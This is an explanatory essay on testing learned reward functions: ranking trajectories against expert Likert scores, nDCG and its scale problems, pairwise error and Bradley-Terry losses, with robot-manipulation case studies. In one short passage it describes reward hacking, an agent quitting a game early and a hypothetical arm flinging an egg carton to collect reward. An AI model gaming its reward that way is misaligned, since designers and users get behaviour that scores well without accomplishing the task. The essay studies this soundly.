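# Testing Learned Reward Functions by How They Rank Trajectories, and How the Result Relates to Expert Likert Scores

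## What is being measured, and why it is hard

A reward function assigns numbers to an agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so researchers, including chatbot developers and roboticists, fit one to human feedback. The result is called a learned reward function, or reward model. It can be wrong, so it needs testing. One test uses recordings of behaviour that were not used in the fitting. The reward function ranks the recordings, human experts score them, typically from 1 to 5, and the researchers check how closely the ranking agrees with the scores.

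### Trajectories, rewards, returns and policies

A robot arm has to carry an egg carton from one end of a table to the other, with an open laptop in between. This example is based on the household and grocery tasks in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), where users wanted eggs kept upright and close to the surface below.

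At every moment the arm is in some state (the position of its joints, the carton and the laptop) and takes some action (a small movement). A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from start to finish, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers along the trajectory is its return:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

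The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum of the rewards, which is enough here.

Suppose an engineer sets the arm's reward at −1 for every step, to discourage slow movement, with a further −4 for each step spent above the laptop and −3 for each step with the carton tilted. Three possible movements compare as follows.

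| Movement | Steps | Steps above laptop | Steps tilted | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop, carton level | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Straight over the laptop, carton level | 5 | 2 | 0 | −13 |
| Around the laptop, carton tilted | 7 | 0 | 4 | −19 |

A ranking test examines the order in which returns place trajectories. A policy is the rule by which the arm picks an action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With these numbers, the arm should learn to go around the laptop. If the engineer had set the laptop penalty at 1 instead of 4, the trajectory over the laptop would have returned −7 and ranked first. The ranking switches at a penalty of 1.5, a threshold the engineer could not have recognized from the number alone.

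Some methods give one score to a whole trajectory, or to a chatbot's whole answer, rather than scoring each step. Ranking works the same way with these methods.

### Why people supply the reward

Researchers usually learn a reward function because penalties that look sensible can turn out wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this tends to happen. Success is hard to define, and a signal that comes only at the end gives the agent little to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for things that usually accompany success, and the agent finds ways to collect them without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking. One agent quit a game early because staying in it brought negative rewards. The egg-carrying arm could also exploit its reward by flinging the carton across the table in two steps, level and clear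 of the laptop. This would earn −2, a higher score than any of the careful movements listed.

People can often recognise a good movement even when they cannot write down what makes it good. Their feedback comes in several forms, each of which loses different information.

In a demonstration, a person steers the robot arm through the whole task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that movement scores highly. The person must be able to perform the task well, which is hard when the arm has many joints, because they have to supply the position of the whole arm at every moment, not just the path of the hand. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

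A correction requires less of the person, who takes a movement the robot proposed and improves part of it, for example by pulling one point of the path away from the laptop. The algorithm treats the new version as better than the old one. Corrections still take effort, and their quality depends on the person's skill.

Comparisons, in which a person watches two movements and picks one, are the most common form of feedback. Choosing is easy, but each choice carries little information and doesn't record how strongly the person preferred it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a small example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People always value actions of type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merit. Type A wins most comparisons, although the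 average value people give type B is 4.

Ratings keep some of that strength of feeling, because the person scores each movement separately. But the rater has no other movement to compare it with, so someone who gives a 4 in the morning has to remember in the afternoon what a 4 looked like.

### Why nobody can simply check the result

A learned reward function is hard to test because the true one is usually not available for comparison. Casper and colleagues point out that people turn to reward modelling mostly where the true reward is unknown. Jain and colleagues assume that each user has a scoring function that reflects how much he values each trajectory, but they state that nobody can observe it. They do not even assume that the user could put numbers on his own preferences.

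Researchers usually test a learned reward function indirectly, by training a policy on it and seeing whether people like what the policy does. Casper and colleagues find this expensive and noisy. A bad result may come from the reward function, but it may equally come from the learning algorithm, the size of the network or the amount of computing spent on training. Their other objection, which seems to me harder to fix, is that human approval is used both to train the reward function and to evaluate the policy. A mistake that people make in the feedback is therefore likely to recur in the evaluation, where it will look like success.

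Even with unlimited feedback, the numbers themselves would stay partly open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions different kinds of data can and cannot tell apart. The simplest case is scale. Multiply every reward in the egg example by ten and the returns become −80, −130 and −190, with the same order and the same best policy. A subtler case is potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

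$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\Phi$ can be almost any function of the state, such as closeness to the far end of the table. The bonuses may change the rewards for single steps a great deal, but over a whole trajectory with $\gamma = 1$ they cancel except at the two ends, so the total rewards of trajectories that share a start and a finish all shift by the same amount. The best policy also stays the same. Skalse and colleagues regard such ambiguity as harmless whenever every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use.

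A step-by-step comparison of two reward functions can show large differences that don't matter. Comparing how the functions rank trajectories avoids much of this problem, which is a good part of the method's appeal. But if the test trajectories start in different states, reward shaping can change the order of their returns without changing the best policy.

### Likert scores and what their numbers mean

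Expert Likert ratings can supply the reference order that a ranking test needs. Rensis Likert devised his scale in 1932 to measure attitudes. In the original design, as *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) explains, respondents mark how far they agree with each of several statements on one topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the answers. The set of statements is the Likert scale, and each statement is a Likert item. Errors in single answers tend to average out over the set.

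Researchers who study reward functions use the term "Likert score" more loosely, usually to mean a single rating of one trajectory from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). There are no other items to offset an error in that rating. This loose usage is widespread. Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers on human-robot interaction and found that 29% called a single item a scale.

The arithmetic that a Likert score permits depends on whether its scale is ordinal or interval, a distinction from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example of an ordinal scale and the Celsius scale as an example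 of an interval scale. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, but an interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

A single Likert rating is ordinal. The step from 4 to 5 may be much larger in the expert's mind than the step from 3 to 4, and this can change conclusions. Suppose one reward function picks two movements that the expert rates 5 and 2, and another picks two movements rated 4 and 4. The second function has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Relabeling the top grade from 5 to 10 preserves the order of the grades but gives the first function the higher average, 6 against 4.

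Stevens tolerated such averages because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Schrum and colleagues are stricter and recommend the median or mode for single items, though they note that statisticians still disagree about which significance tests such data allow. Counting the pairs of trajectories that a reward function ranks correctly uses only the order of the scores, while averaging the scores or measuring prediction error also uses the distances between them.

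### Two meanings of "ranking loss"

In machine learning, a loss is a number that gets smaller as a model gets better. A ranking loss gets larger as a model's ordering differs more from a reference ordering. Researchers use ranking losses for two purposes, and using the same name for both can cause confusion.

One job is training. For comparisons, the standard choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in return into a probability that a person will prefer one trajectory. The loss for one pair is

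$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{R(\tau_{\text{worse}}) - R(\tau_{\text{better}})}\right)$$

where "better" and "worse" record the person's choice. The algorithm adjusts the reward function to shrink the sum of these terms over all training pairs. If someone prefers the trip around the laptop to the trip over it, the returns of −8 and −13 give a loss of about 0.007. Divide every reward by ten and the loss rises to about 0.47, although the ranking is the same. The training loss therefore depends on the size of the gaps as well as on the order.

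The other job is testing, which measures how well a finished reward function orders new trajectories. For this, it is enough to count the pairs it orders wrongly. Suppose an expert rates the three movements in the table 5, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. With the laptop penalty at 1, the reward function wrongly ranks the trip over the laptop above the level trip around it but orders the other two pairs correctly, so its error is one in three. This count is a poor training objective because a small adjustment to the reward function usually doesn't change the count, so the algorithm has no direction in which to improve.

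In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues with a "ranking loss method for test sets of trajectories" for testing reward models. They describe the result as a quantitative measure of the reward model's fidelity, based on comparison with experts' known Likert scores, but give no formula. Jain and colleagues, who kept the expert ratings away from their learning algorithms, actually report normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It adds up the expert scores of the trajectories that the model ranks highest, gives more weight to the top places, and divides by the best possible sum. Because nDCG is a gain rather than a loss, higher is better, and 1 is perfect. It depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, because it adds them up.

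In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues advise evaluating both the reward model and the policy. The policy is what people want in the end, and a good one often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

### Four answers to "what is fidelity?"

Fidelity is how closely a learned reward function reproduces the judgement that its makers wanted to capture. Researchers have made this precise in four ways:

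- A faithful reward function ranks trajectories as the expert's scores do.
- It agrees with the choices people make between pairs of trajectories, which is what the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures.
- It reproduces the scores themselves, so that a movement the expert rated 4 gets a number close to 4.
- It matches a reward function that the researchers already know, and the behaviour which that function produces, although *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares only the rankings because training policies would cost too much.

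## Ranking test trajectories against expert scores

There is a good case for keeping expert ratings out of training, as Jain and colleagues did. To learn from ratings, a robot would need them for movements throughout its workspace, and a person would have to give each movement an absolute score, whereas a correction only has to make the robot's proposal somewhat better. Ratings are easier to collect for a test because the set of trajectories is fixed. An expert rates the set once, and researchers can then use those ratings to evaluate any number of algorithms after every round of training.

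A modest number of ratings is also enough to order many pairs of trajectories. The household tasks in this work had 60 labelled trajectories each on average. If an expert spread 60 ratings evenly over five grades, 1,440 of the 1,770 possible pairs would be ordered and the other 330 would be tied. People also answer a different question in the test than in training, so a bias specific to corrections need not recur in the grading. This partly addresses the concern of Casper and colleagues that human approval is used both to train a reward function and to judge the result.

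The top of the ranking should also count the most, because a robot working alone carries out whichever movement it ranks first. Swapping the thirtieth and thirty-first movements doesn't change what the robot does.

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) divides the labour in a similar way on a much larger scale. The researchers trained robot reward models on 181,692 samples labelled by another model (distillation) and kept 7,030 samples that people had rated in whole numbers from 1 to 5 for the test. The claim that ratings are hard to learn from now looks weaker, though. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents R4, a method that trains directly on people's ratings of trajectory segments. It worked with real users' ratings, even when a user had put only one trajectory in certain grades.

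### Learning a ranking from small corrections

Jain and colleagues give each trajectory $y$ in a setting $x$ a score that is linear in its features:

$$s(x, y; w) = w \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The list of features $\phi$ describes the trajectory in numbers, and the robot learns the weights $w$. One group of features covers the objects near the path. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic. Wherever the path comes close to an object or passes above it, the features record the distance in three directions and whether the object lies directly below. Each pair of labels has its own weights, so what the robot learns about a cup of water and a laptop also applies to a bowl of soup and a phone.

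The other group has 75 features: 27 describe the shape of the arm, 28 describe how the carried object tilts and shakes, and 20 describe its distance from nearby surfaces and from the goal. The researchers cut each trajectory into three parts and compute most of the features for each part, because a robot may need more care when it sets something down than when it lifts it. Features such as the greatest tilt in each part describe a whole part of the movement, so the score is not strictly a return.

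Learning goes in rounds. A planner generates candidate trajectories, and the robot ranks them by its current score and proposes the top one. The user either accepts it or supplies something better, by clicking on a lower-ranked trajectory, pushing the arm into a new position, or dragging a point of the path on a screen. If $\bar{y}$ is the improved trajectory and $y$ the robot's proposal, the weights change by the difference between their features:

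$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, \bar{y}) - \phi(x, y)$$

This is a version of the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, and Jain and colleagues call it the Trajectory Preference Perceptron (TPP).

A simplified version of the egg carton example has three features: the number of steps, the number of steps above the laptop and the number of steps with the carton tilted. The level trip around the laptop has features (8, 0, 0), the trip over the laptop (5, 2, 0) and the tilted trip (7, 0, 4). All weights start at zero, so the three trips tie. If the robot proposes the trip over the laptop and the user replaces it with the level trip, the weights become (8, 0, 0) − (5, 2, 0) = (3, −2, 0). The level trip then scores 24, the tilted trip 21 and the trip over the laptop 11.

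The level trip now correctly ranks first. But the better movement happened to be longer, so the weights also give long movements higher scores, and the tilted trip ranks above the trip over the laptop. The expert would reverse those two, having rated the level trip 5, the tilted trip 1 and the trip over the laptop 2. The user has no reason to object because the top movement is right, so the mistake lower in the ranking can remain.

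The theory behind the algorithm is also about the top of the list. Jain and colleagues measure success by average regret over $T$ rounds:

$$REG_T = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s^*(x_t, y_t^*) - s^*(x_t, y_t) \right]$$

Here $s^*$ is the user's hidden scoring function, $y_t^*$ is the best trajectory by that function, and $y_t$ is the one the robot proposed. The guarantee requires each correction to close, on average, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in score between the proposal and the best trajectory. If the proposal is worth 2 to the user and the best trajectory is worth 5, then with $\alpha = 1/3$ the corrected trajectory must be worth at least 3 on average. When users meet this condition and the hidden score is linear in the chosen features, average regret over $T$ rounds falls at least as fast as a constant divided by $\alpha\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds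 halves the bound. Corrections that fall short of the condition add a further term to the bound, so a persistent bias in the feedback can keep average regret from reaching zero.

### One expert, or several?

The researchers tried this on 35 household tasks with a PR2 robot and 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter robot. Some tasks were difficult because of the carried object, such as a flower vase that had to stay upright. Others were difficult because of the surroundings, such as water near a laptop, or because a person was standing close to a knife or a hot drink. For the test, experts scored 2,100 household trajectories and 1,300 grocery trajectories on a scale from 1 to 5.

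Training and testing are less separate for the trajectories than for the labels, because after the first round TPP has already received feedback on the task it is being tested on. It is also unclear from the papers whether the same person gave both the feedback and the ratings in these experiments. If so, the test measures how quickly the method learns one person's preferences, which is a useful result but a narrower one than it appears.

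One expert labelled the grocery trajectories, but the household labels may come from one person or more. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) published the grocery half first, in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, and write that "an expert" labelled the 1,300 trajectories. Jain, Sharma and Saxena added the household half in *Beyond Geometric Path Planning*. They use the phrase "experts labels" for both sets but then refer to "our expert", and the later journal paper does the same.

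None of the three papers reports agreement between raters, which can't be measured with a single rater. The researchers could still have shown the expert some trajectories twice and reported how often the rating changed. The labels rest on what the authors call "subjective human preferences", and two of the five people who later trained the grocery robot seem not to have shared the expert's preferences.

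### Discounted cumulative gain

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) introduced nDCG in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*. They graded documents from 0 to 3 and treated the grade as the gain that a reader gets from the document, because tests that counted every document as either relevant or irrelevant gave a search engine as much credit for a barely useful document as for an excellent one.

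Järvelin and Kekäläinen reduced the grades of lower-ranked documents because a reader is less likely to reach them. Dividing each grade by the document's rank seemed too harsh to them, so they divided by the logarithm of the rank. With a base-2 logarithm, a document ranked 1,024th still counts for a tenth of its grade.

In the version that Jain and colleagues use, $l_i$ is the expert's Likert score for the trajectory in place $i$ of the robot's ranking:

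$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{l_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

IDCG is the DCG of the trajectories ranked by expert score from highest to lowest. The first three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and all places below $k$ have a weight of zero.

The "+1" inside the logarithm gives the first place more weight than the second. Järvelin and Kekäläinen instead leave the first place undiscounted and divide by $\log i$ from the second place on. With logarithms to base 2, this gives the first two places equal weight, so swapping the best and second-best movements would not change the score. That may be tolerable for a person reading search results, but it would be strange to ignore the swap when a robot carries out only the first movement.

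Jain and colleagues report the measure at $k = 1$ for robots that work alone, such as one at a grocery checkout, because the robot executes only its top-ranked movement. They report it at $k = 3$ for robots under human supervision, as on an assembly line, where a person can choose among a few proposals. At $k = 1$ the formula reduces to the label of the robot's first choice divided by the best label available. One minus this ratio is the gap between the best label and the chosen movement's label, as a fraction of the best label. This gap is an observable counterpart of the regret in the theory, with the expert's label replacing the hidden score.

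### How the four methods compared

The researchers compared TPP with three other planners. The geometric planner looks for a path without collisions and ignores preferences. The manual planner adds hand-written rules, such as keeping a glass of water upright, but the researchers found some preferences hard to write as rules, such as not carrying heavy things over fragile ones. MMP-online adapts an earlier method, maximum margin planning, which was designed for perfect demonstrations. It treats each correction as a perfect demonstration, so it accumulates contradictory examples. The researchers chose one of its settings in hindsight, which gave it an advantage they call unfair.

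| Method | Grocery, nDCG@1 | Grocery, nDCG@3 | Household, nDCG@1 | Household, nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric planner | .40 | .39 | .38 | .40 |
| Manual planner | .57 | .57 | .44 | .48 |
| MMP-online | .45 | .46 | .54 | .55 |
| TPP | .89 | .83 | .85 | .78 |

If every task included at least one movement with a label of 5, the numbers at $k = 1$ can be converted directly into expert scores. TPP's first choice in the grocery tasks would have had an average label of about 4.5, and the geometric planner's first choice about 2. The differences are large enough that a minor change to the measure would probably not put another method ahead of TPP.

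The scores behind these averages varied by type of task. MMP-online's household average of .54 combines .83 on tasks where only the carried object matters with .36 on tasks near people. TPP also did worst on household tasks near people, with .78 at $k = 1$ and .66 at $k = 3$.

TPP's score is lower at $k = 3$ than at $k = 1$ in every kind of task. The formula does not explain this drop, since a random ranking scores at least as well at $k = 3$ as at $k = 1$, because the second and third movements in the ideal ranking are no better than the first. A likely explanation, as in the egg example, is that users correct the top movement and stop when they are satisfied with it, so the robot gets little information about the rest of the order.

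The same measure can also show which features matter most. In the 2013 paper, Jain and colleagues ran TPP on the grocery tasks with one group of features at a time. Features of the carried object's movement gave .86 at $k = 1$, compared with .89 for all features together. Features of the arm's shape gave .80, those for pairs of objects .76, and those for the distance to surfaces .75.

All these figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from a robot that knows nothing about the task, so they reflect both how fast the robot learns and how good the final result is. A learner that scores 0.44 for two rounds and 0.94 for the other eighteen averages 0.89, and so does one that climbs steadily from 0.78 to a perfect 1.00. Someone who wants a robot that is useful within minutes may prefer the first, but the average hides the fact that the second ends with a more faithful reward function.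 The learning curves are better evidence of final quality, and they show that robots with earlier training on similar tasks start higher but that robots without it eventually catch up. Learning is hardest when both the object and the surroundings are new.

### A rival trained on the expert's labels

Jain and colleagues also used SVM-rank, a standard method for learning to rank, to train a system called Oracle-svm on trajectories labelled by the expert. Oracle-svm then ranked the trajectories of new tasks once, without feedback. They call it unrealisable in practice, because nobody could label enough of the space of possible movements. They included it as an upper bound on how well a system can generalise to a new task.

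Before any feedback, Oracle-svm ranked trajectories better than TPP. This offers some reassurance that the test is sound, since a model trained on an expert's scores should do well when it is graded against the same kind of score. TPP overtook Oracle-svm after an average of about five rounds of feedback.

This comparison does not establish that corrections are better than ratings in general, because the two systems had different information. TPP received feedback on the new task, but Oracle-svm could not be updated without the expert's labels for the test trajectories. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that about five corrections on the task at hand are more useful than many ratings from other tasks. A test of which form of feedback is more informative would have to give both systems the same amount of human effort on the same task.

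### What happens when the grades change their numbers

Suppose an expert gives five trajectories the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a model ranks them in the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 1. Its first choice has a label of 4 where 5 was available, so nDCG@1 is 0.80. For the top three,

$$\mathrm{DCG@3} = 4 + \frac{5}{1.585} + \frac{2}{2} = 8.15, \qquad \mathrm{IDCG@3} = 5 + \frac{4}{1.585} + \frac{3}{2} = 9.02$$

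and nDCG@3 is 0.90. That sounds excellent until one works out what a bad model would get. A model that reverses the order completely, putting the worst movement first, still gets 0.42. A random order has an average label of 3 in every place and gets 0.71 on average. So on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1, guessing is already most of the way to 0.90.

The expert could just as well have used the grades 0 to 4. Nothing about the order would change, and neither would the gaps between the grades. The results do change:

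| Gain for the five grades | Model's order | Reversed order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The last row uses another common definition, in which the gain is $2^{l} - 1$ instead of $l$. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that have to suit individual users, uses this version. It grades items by their place in a reference ranking, so the lowest of five items gets 1 and the highest gets 5. This requires no Likert scores, but the exponential gain makes the step from grade 4 to grade 5 eight times as large as the step from grade 1 to grade 2.

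So nDCG treats Likert scores as quantities with a true zero, like the zero of length or weight. An interval scale isn't enough, because its zero point is arbitrary. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's scale had something close to a true zero, because a grade of 0 meant that a document had no value to the reader. On the robots' scale, the worst movement is labeled 1, so a robot that picks it gets a fifth of the gain of a perfect movement.

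Changing the zero point of the labels cannot reverse the order of two models on a single task, because both models' scores are divided by the same ideal value. It can reverse their order when researchers average over tasks. For example, suppose the best movement has a label of 5 in one task and 2 in another. Model A chooses the best movement in the first task and a movement labeled 1 in the second, for an average nDCG@1 of 0.75. Model B chooses a movement labeled 2 in the first task and the best movement in the second, for an average of 0.70. If the labels run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, A's average falls to 0.50 and B's to 0.63, which puts B ahead.

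There is a simple partial remedy, which is to measure how far a model gets from chance to perfection:

$$\frac{\mathrm{nDCG} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

In the example, this gives 0.67 whether the grades run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 4, because adding a constant to every label changes the scores of the model's order, the ideal order and the random order by the same amount. A score of 0 now means the ranking is no better than guessing, and the reversed order gets −1. The remedy does not correct for unequal steps between grades, so the same ranking gets 0.60 with the exponential gains.

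Interpreting an nDCG score requires knowing the chance level, which depends on how the expert's labels are distributed. Where a task offers many trajectories, including several with a label of 5, chance is the average label divided by five. Jain and colleagues report neither the distribution nor a chance level for nDCG. In the companion paper, they mark chance on the graph of users' own ratings but not on the nDCG graphs. The geometric planner is the nearest substitute, since it ignores preferences, and its scores of about .40 suggest that most of the available movements were poor. However, it does not choose at random, and it might do worse than chance if direct paths tend to pass over laptops and people.

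The missing baseline matters more for longer lists. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that without a cut-off at $k$, the standard nDCG of every ranking function tends to 1 as the list grows. The logarithmic discount reduces the weight of lower places so slowly that together they eventually outweigh the top. The effect is visible even with five trajectories, where a random order gets 0.71 for the top three places and 0.86 for the whole list.

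Wang and colleagues also prove that if two ranking functions differ substantially, nDCG will score the same one higher on almost every sufficiently large data set. This result supports using nDCG to compare methods on the same trajectories, as Jain and colleagues did, but it doesn't support reading a value of .89 by itself as high fidelity.

Researchers on search engines also dispute whether nDCG values have equal steps, which matters when averaging them. One proposal is to list all the values a measure can take and space them evenly. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) reports that nDCG correlates with its evenly spaced version at above 0.9, so averaging the original values may do little harm in practice. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that nDCG@10 has 1,024 evenly spaced values in one version and 768 in the version of Järvelin and Kekäläinen,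 so the new scale still depends on the formula. It also ties the question of equal steps to how useful the results seem to users. For a robot, the corresponding question is whether carrying out a trajectory rated 4 instead of one rated 5 is as great a loss as carrying out one rated 1 instead of one rated 2. The two losses are probably unequal if a 1 means that a knife passes close to someone's face.

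### Crowd labels and a count of wrong orders

Jain, Das and colleagues (2014), in *PlanIt*, tested a learned reward function with two measures, one of which avoids these difficulties. Their robot had to move through rooms without disturbing people, for instance by not crossing between a viewer and the television. Instead of an expert, visitors to a website watched videos, mostly under 15 seconds long, and marked stretches of the robot's path as bad, neutral or good. The dataset contained 2,500 trajectories in 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms.

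The researchers turned the three words into the scores 1, 3 and 5 and gave each trajectory the score of its worst stretch, reasoning that a single bad moment spoils the whole movement. This is sensible for a robot that might walk into someone's conversation, but a path with one bad moment gets the same score as a path with five, so the test cannot show whether a model distinguishes them.

The model assigns costs, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward. Its 30 parameters describe how much a robot disturbs each of six activities, such as watching, working or walking, from different distances and angles. The algorithm fits these parameters to the stretches that users marked as bad. It also has to estimate which activity the robot disturbed, because users did not say. Unlike the robot arms, this robot learned from the same kind of label that was later used to test it, but the tests were always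 in rooms it had not seen.

The additional measure is the misclassification rate. For each trajectory, the researchers calculate the share of higher-scored trajectories to which the model wrongly assigns a higher cost. They then average these shares over the data set. Only the order of the scores matters, so changing 1, 3 and 5 to 0, 1 and 100 would have no effect, whereas nDCG depends on the numerical values, which no user chose. A random ranking always has a misclassification rate close to one half.

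The averaging gives more weight to mistakes among the best trajectories, much as nDCG does, but without treating the grades as amounts. In the example with the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, the model puts two of ten pairs in the wrong order, an error of 0.20, but the misclassification rate is 0.33. Only one trajectory is better than the one labeled 4, and the model ranks it lower, so the share for label 4 is 1. Three trajectories are better than the one labeled 2, and the model ranks one of them lower, so the share for label 2 is a third. The shares for labels 3 and 1 are zero, and label 5 is left out because no trajectory is better. The average of the four shares is 0.33.

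| Method | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | .52 | .48 |
| Keeping away from objects | .46 | .42 |
| Counting interruptions by hand-written rules | .30 | .23 |
| TPP | .33 | .34 |
| PlanIt, trained on the same kind of room | .32 | .19 |
| PlanIt, trained on the other kind of room | .27 | .17 |

Keeping away from objects does little better than chance, the first row of the table. PlanIt has the lowest error, and Jain and colleagues report that it also ranks best by nDCG. They attribute part of its lead over TPP to crowdsourcing. TPP learns from corrections, which take longer to collect, so it had trained on fewer rooms. PlanIt's lead over the hand-written rules is less secure. In bedrooms its error is .27 against .30 for the rules, with a standard error of .04 on each, and it does slightly worse than the rules there when trained only on other bedrooms.

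## Counting agreement with pairwise preferences

*PlanIt*'s misclassification rate depends only on which of two paths has the higher score, so the researchers could have calculated it from comparisons alone. Many researchers collect comparisons instead of scores. The usual reason, given by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Learning with Trees*, is that a person comparing two movements doesn't have to hold an absolute scale in memory, where it tends to shift over time. If comparisons are more reliable, it makes sense to define fidelity as the share of comparisons that a reward function orders correctly.

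Comparisons are reliable, but they provide limited information. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* notes that each comparison carries a single bit, and that someone who watches two poor movements can at best call them equal. Sixty ratings can order 1,440 pairs of trajectories, whereas sixty comparisons order only sixty pairs, plus any that follow by transitivity. The paper also cites a study in which people found rating less effortful than comparing, so researchers disagree about whether comparisons are easier.

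### Two losses for the same comparisons

In its general form, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_j$ to trajectory $\tau_i$ as

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)}{\beta}\right)}$$

When two trajectories have equal returns, each is chosen with probability one half, and the choice becomes more predictable as the gap between their returns grows. The temperature $\beta$ sets how large the gap must be before the choice is nearly certain. When $\beta$ is very high, the probability is close to one half for every pair.

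Bewley and colleagues define two losses on a set $\mathcal{L}$ of comparisons, where each entry $(i, j)$ records that the person preferred $\tau_j$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NLL}} = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{L}} -\log P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i), \qquad \ell_{0\text{-}1} = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbb{I}\left[P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) \le 0.5\right]$$

The negative log-likelihood, or log-loss, is the usual training loss with a temperature added, and it is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the person made. The 0-1 loss adds one for every pair in which the preferred trajectory does not have the higher return, so a tie in the returns counts as an error. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the pairwise error. With a temperature of 1, a single comparison contributes the following amounts:

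| Return of preferred minus return of rejected | Predicted probability of the choice | 0-1 loss | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.644 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.744 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 1 | 5.007 |

Gaps of 5 and 0.1 in the right direction have the same 0-1 loss but very different log-losses. If the gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the reward function and the log-loss barely change, but the 0-1 loss goes from 0 to 1.

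Rescaling the rewards can raise or lower the log-loss. Suppose a reward function orders nine of ten pairs correctly and one wrongly, always with a gap of 1. Its average log-loss is 0.41. Doubling every reward lowers this to 0.33, and multiplying every reward by five raises it to 0.51, while the pairwise error stays at 0.10. The best gap is about 2.2, where the model gives the trajectory it ranks higher a 90% probability of being preferred, matching its accuracy. The log-loss therefore measures calibration as well as order, which is useful for judging how confident a reward model's preferences are. But two reward functions with the same ranking and the same best policy can have different log-losses, so a fair comparison would first fit a temperature to each.

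Researchers normally use the 0-1 loss only for testing, but Bewley and colleagues also trained on it. Their reward function is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50, with a fixed reward at the end of each branch. The algorithm tries every possible new question and keeps the one that removes the most errors, rather than making small adjustments to numbers. They also tried choosing questions by log-loss, but this was much slower and overfitted more.

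The trees were tested on three simulated flying tasks, with a known reward function used in place of a person to make 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, about 5% of the possible pairs. In two of the tasks, the trees ended with fewer errors than neural networks did, but the networks produced policies that lost less of the true reward. The errors were counted on the same comparisons used to build the trees, so the trees' lower count may be partly due to overfitting. This result is therefore weaker evidence against the 0-1 loss than it would be on held-out pairs.

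### From Likert scores to pairs

Researchers who have only Likert scores can still count agreement on pairs. Any two trajectories with different scores form a comparison, and the one with the higher score is preferred. Five trajectories scored 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give ten comparisons, and the pair scored 5 and 1 counts as much as the pair scored 5 and 4.

Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals one minus twice the pairwise error. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for a random one, whatever scores the expert gave. It therefore has a fixed chance level, unlike nDCG.

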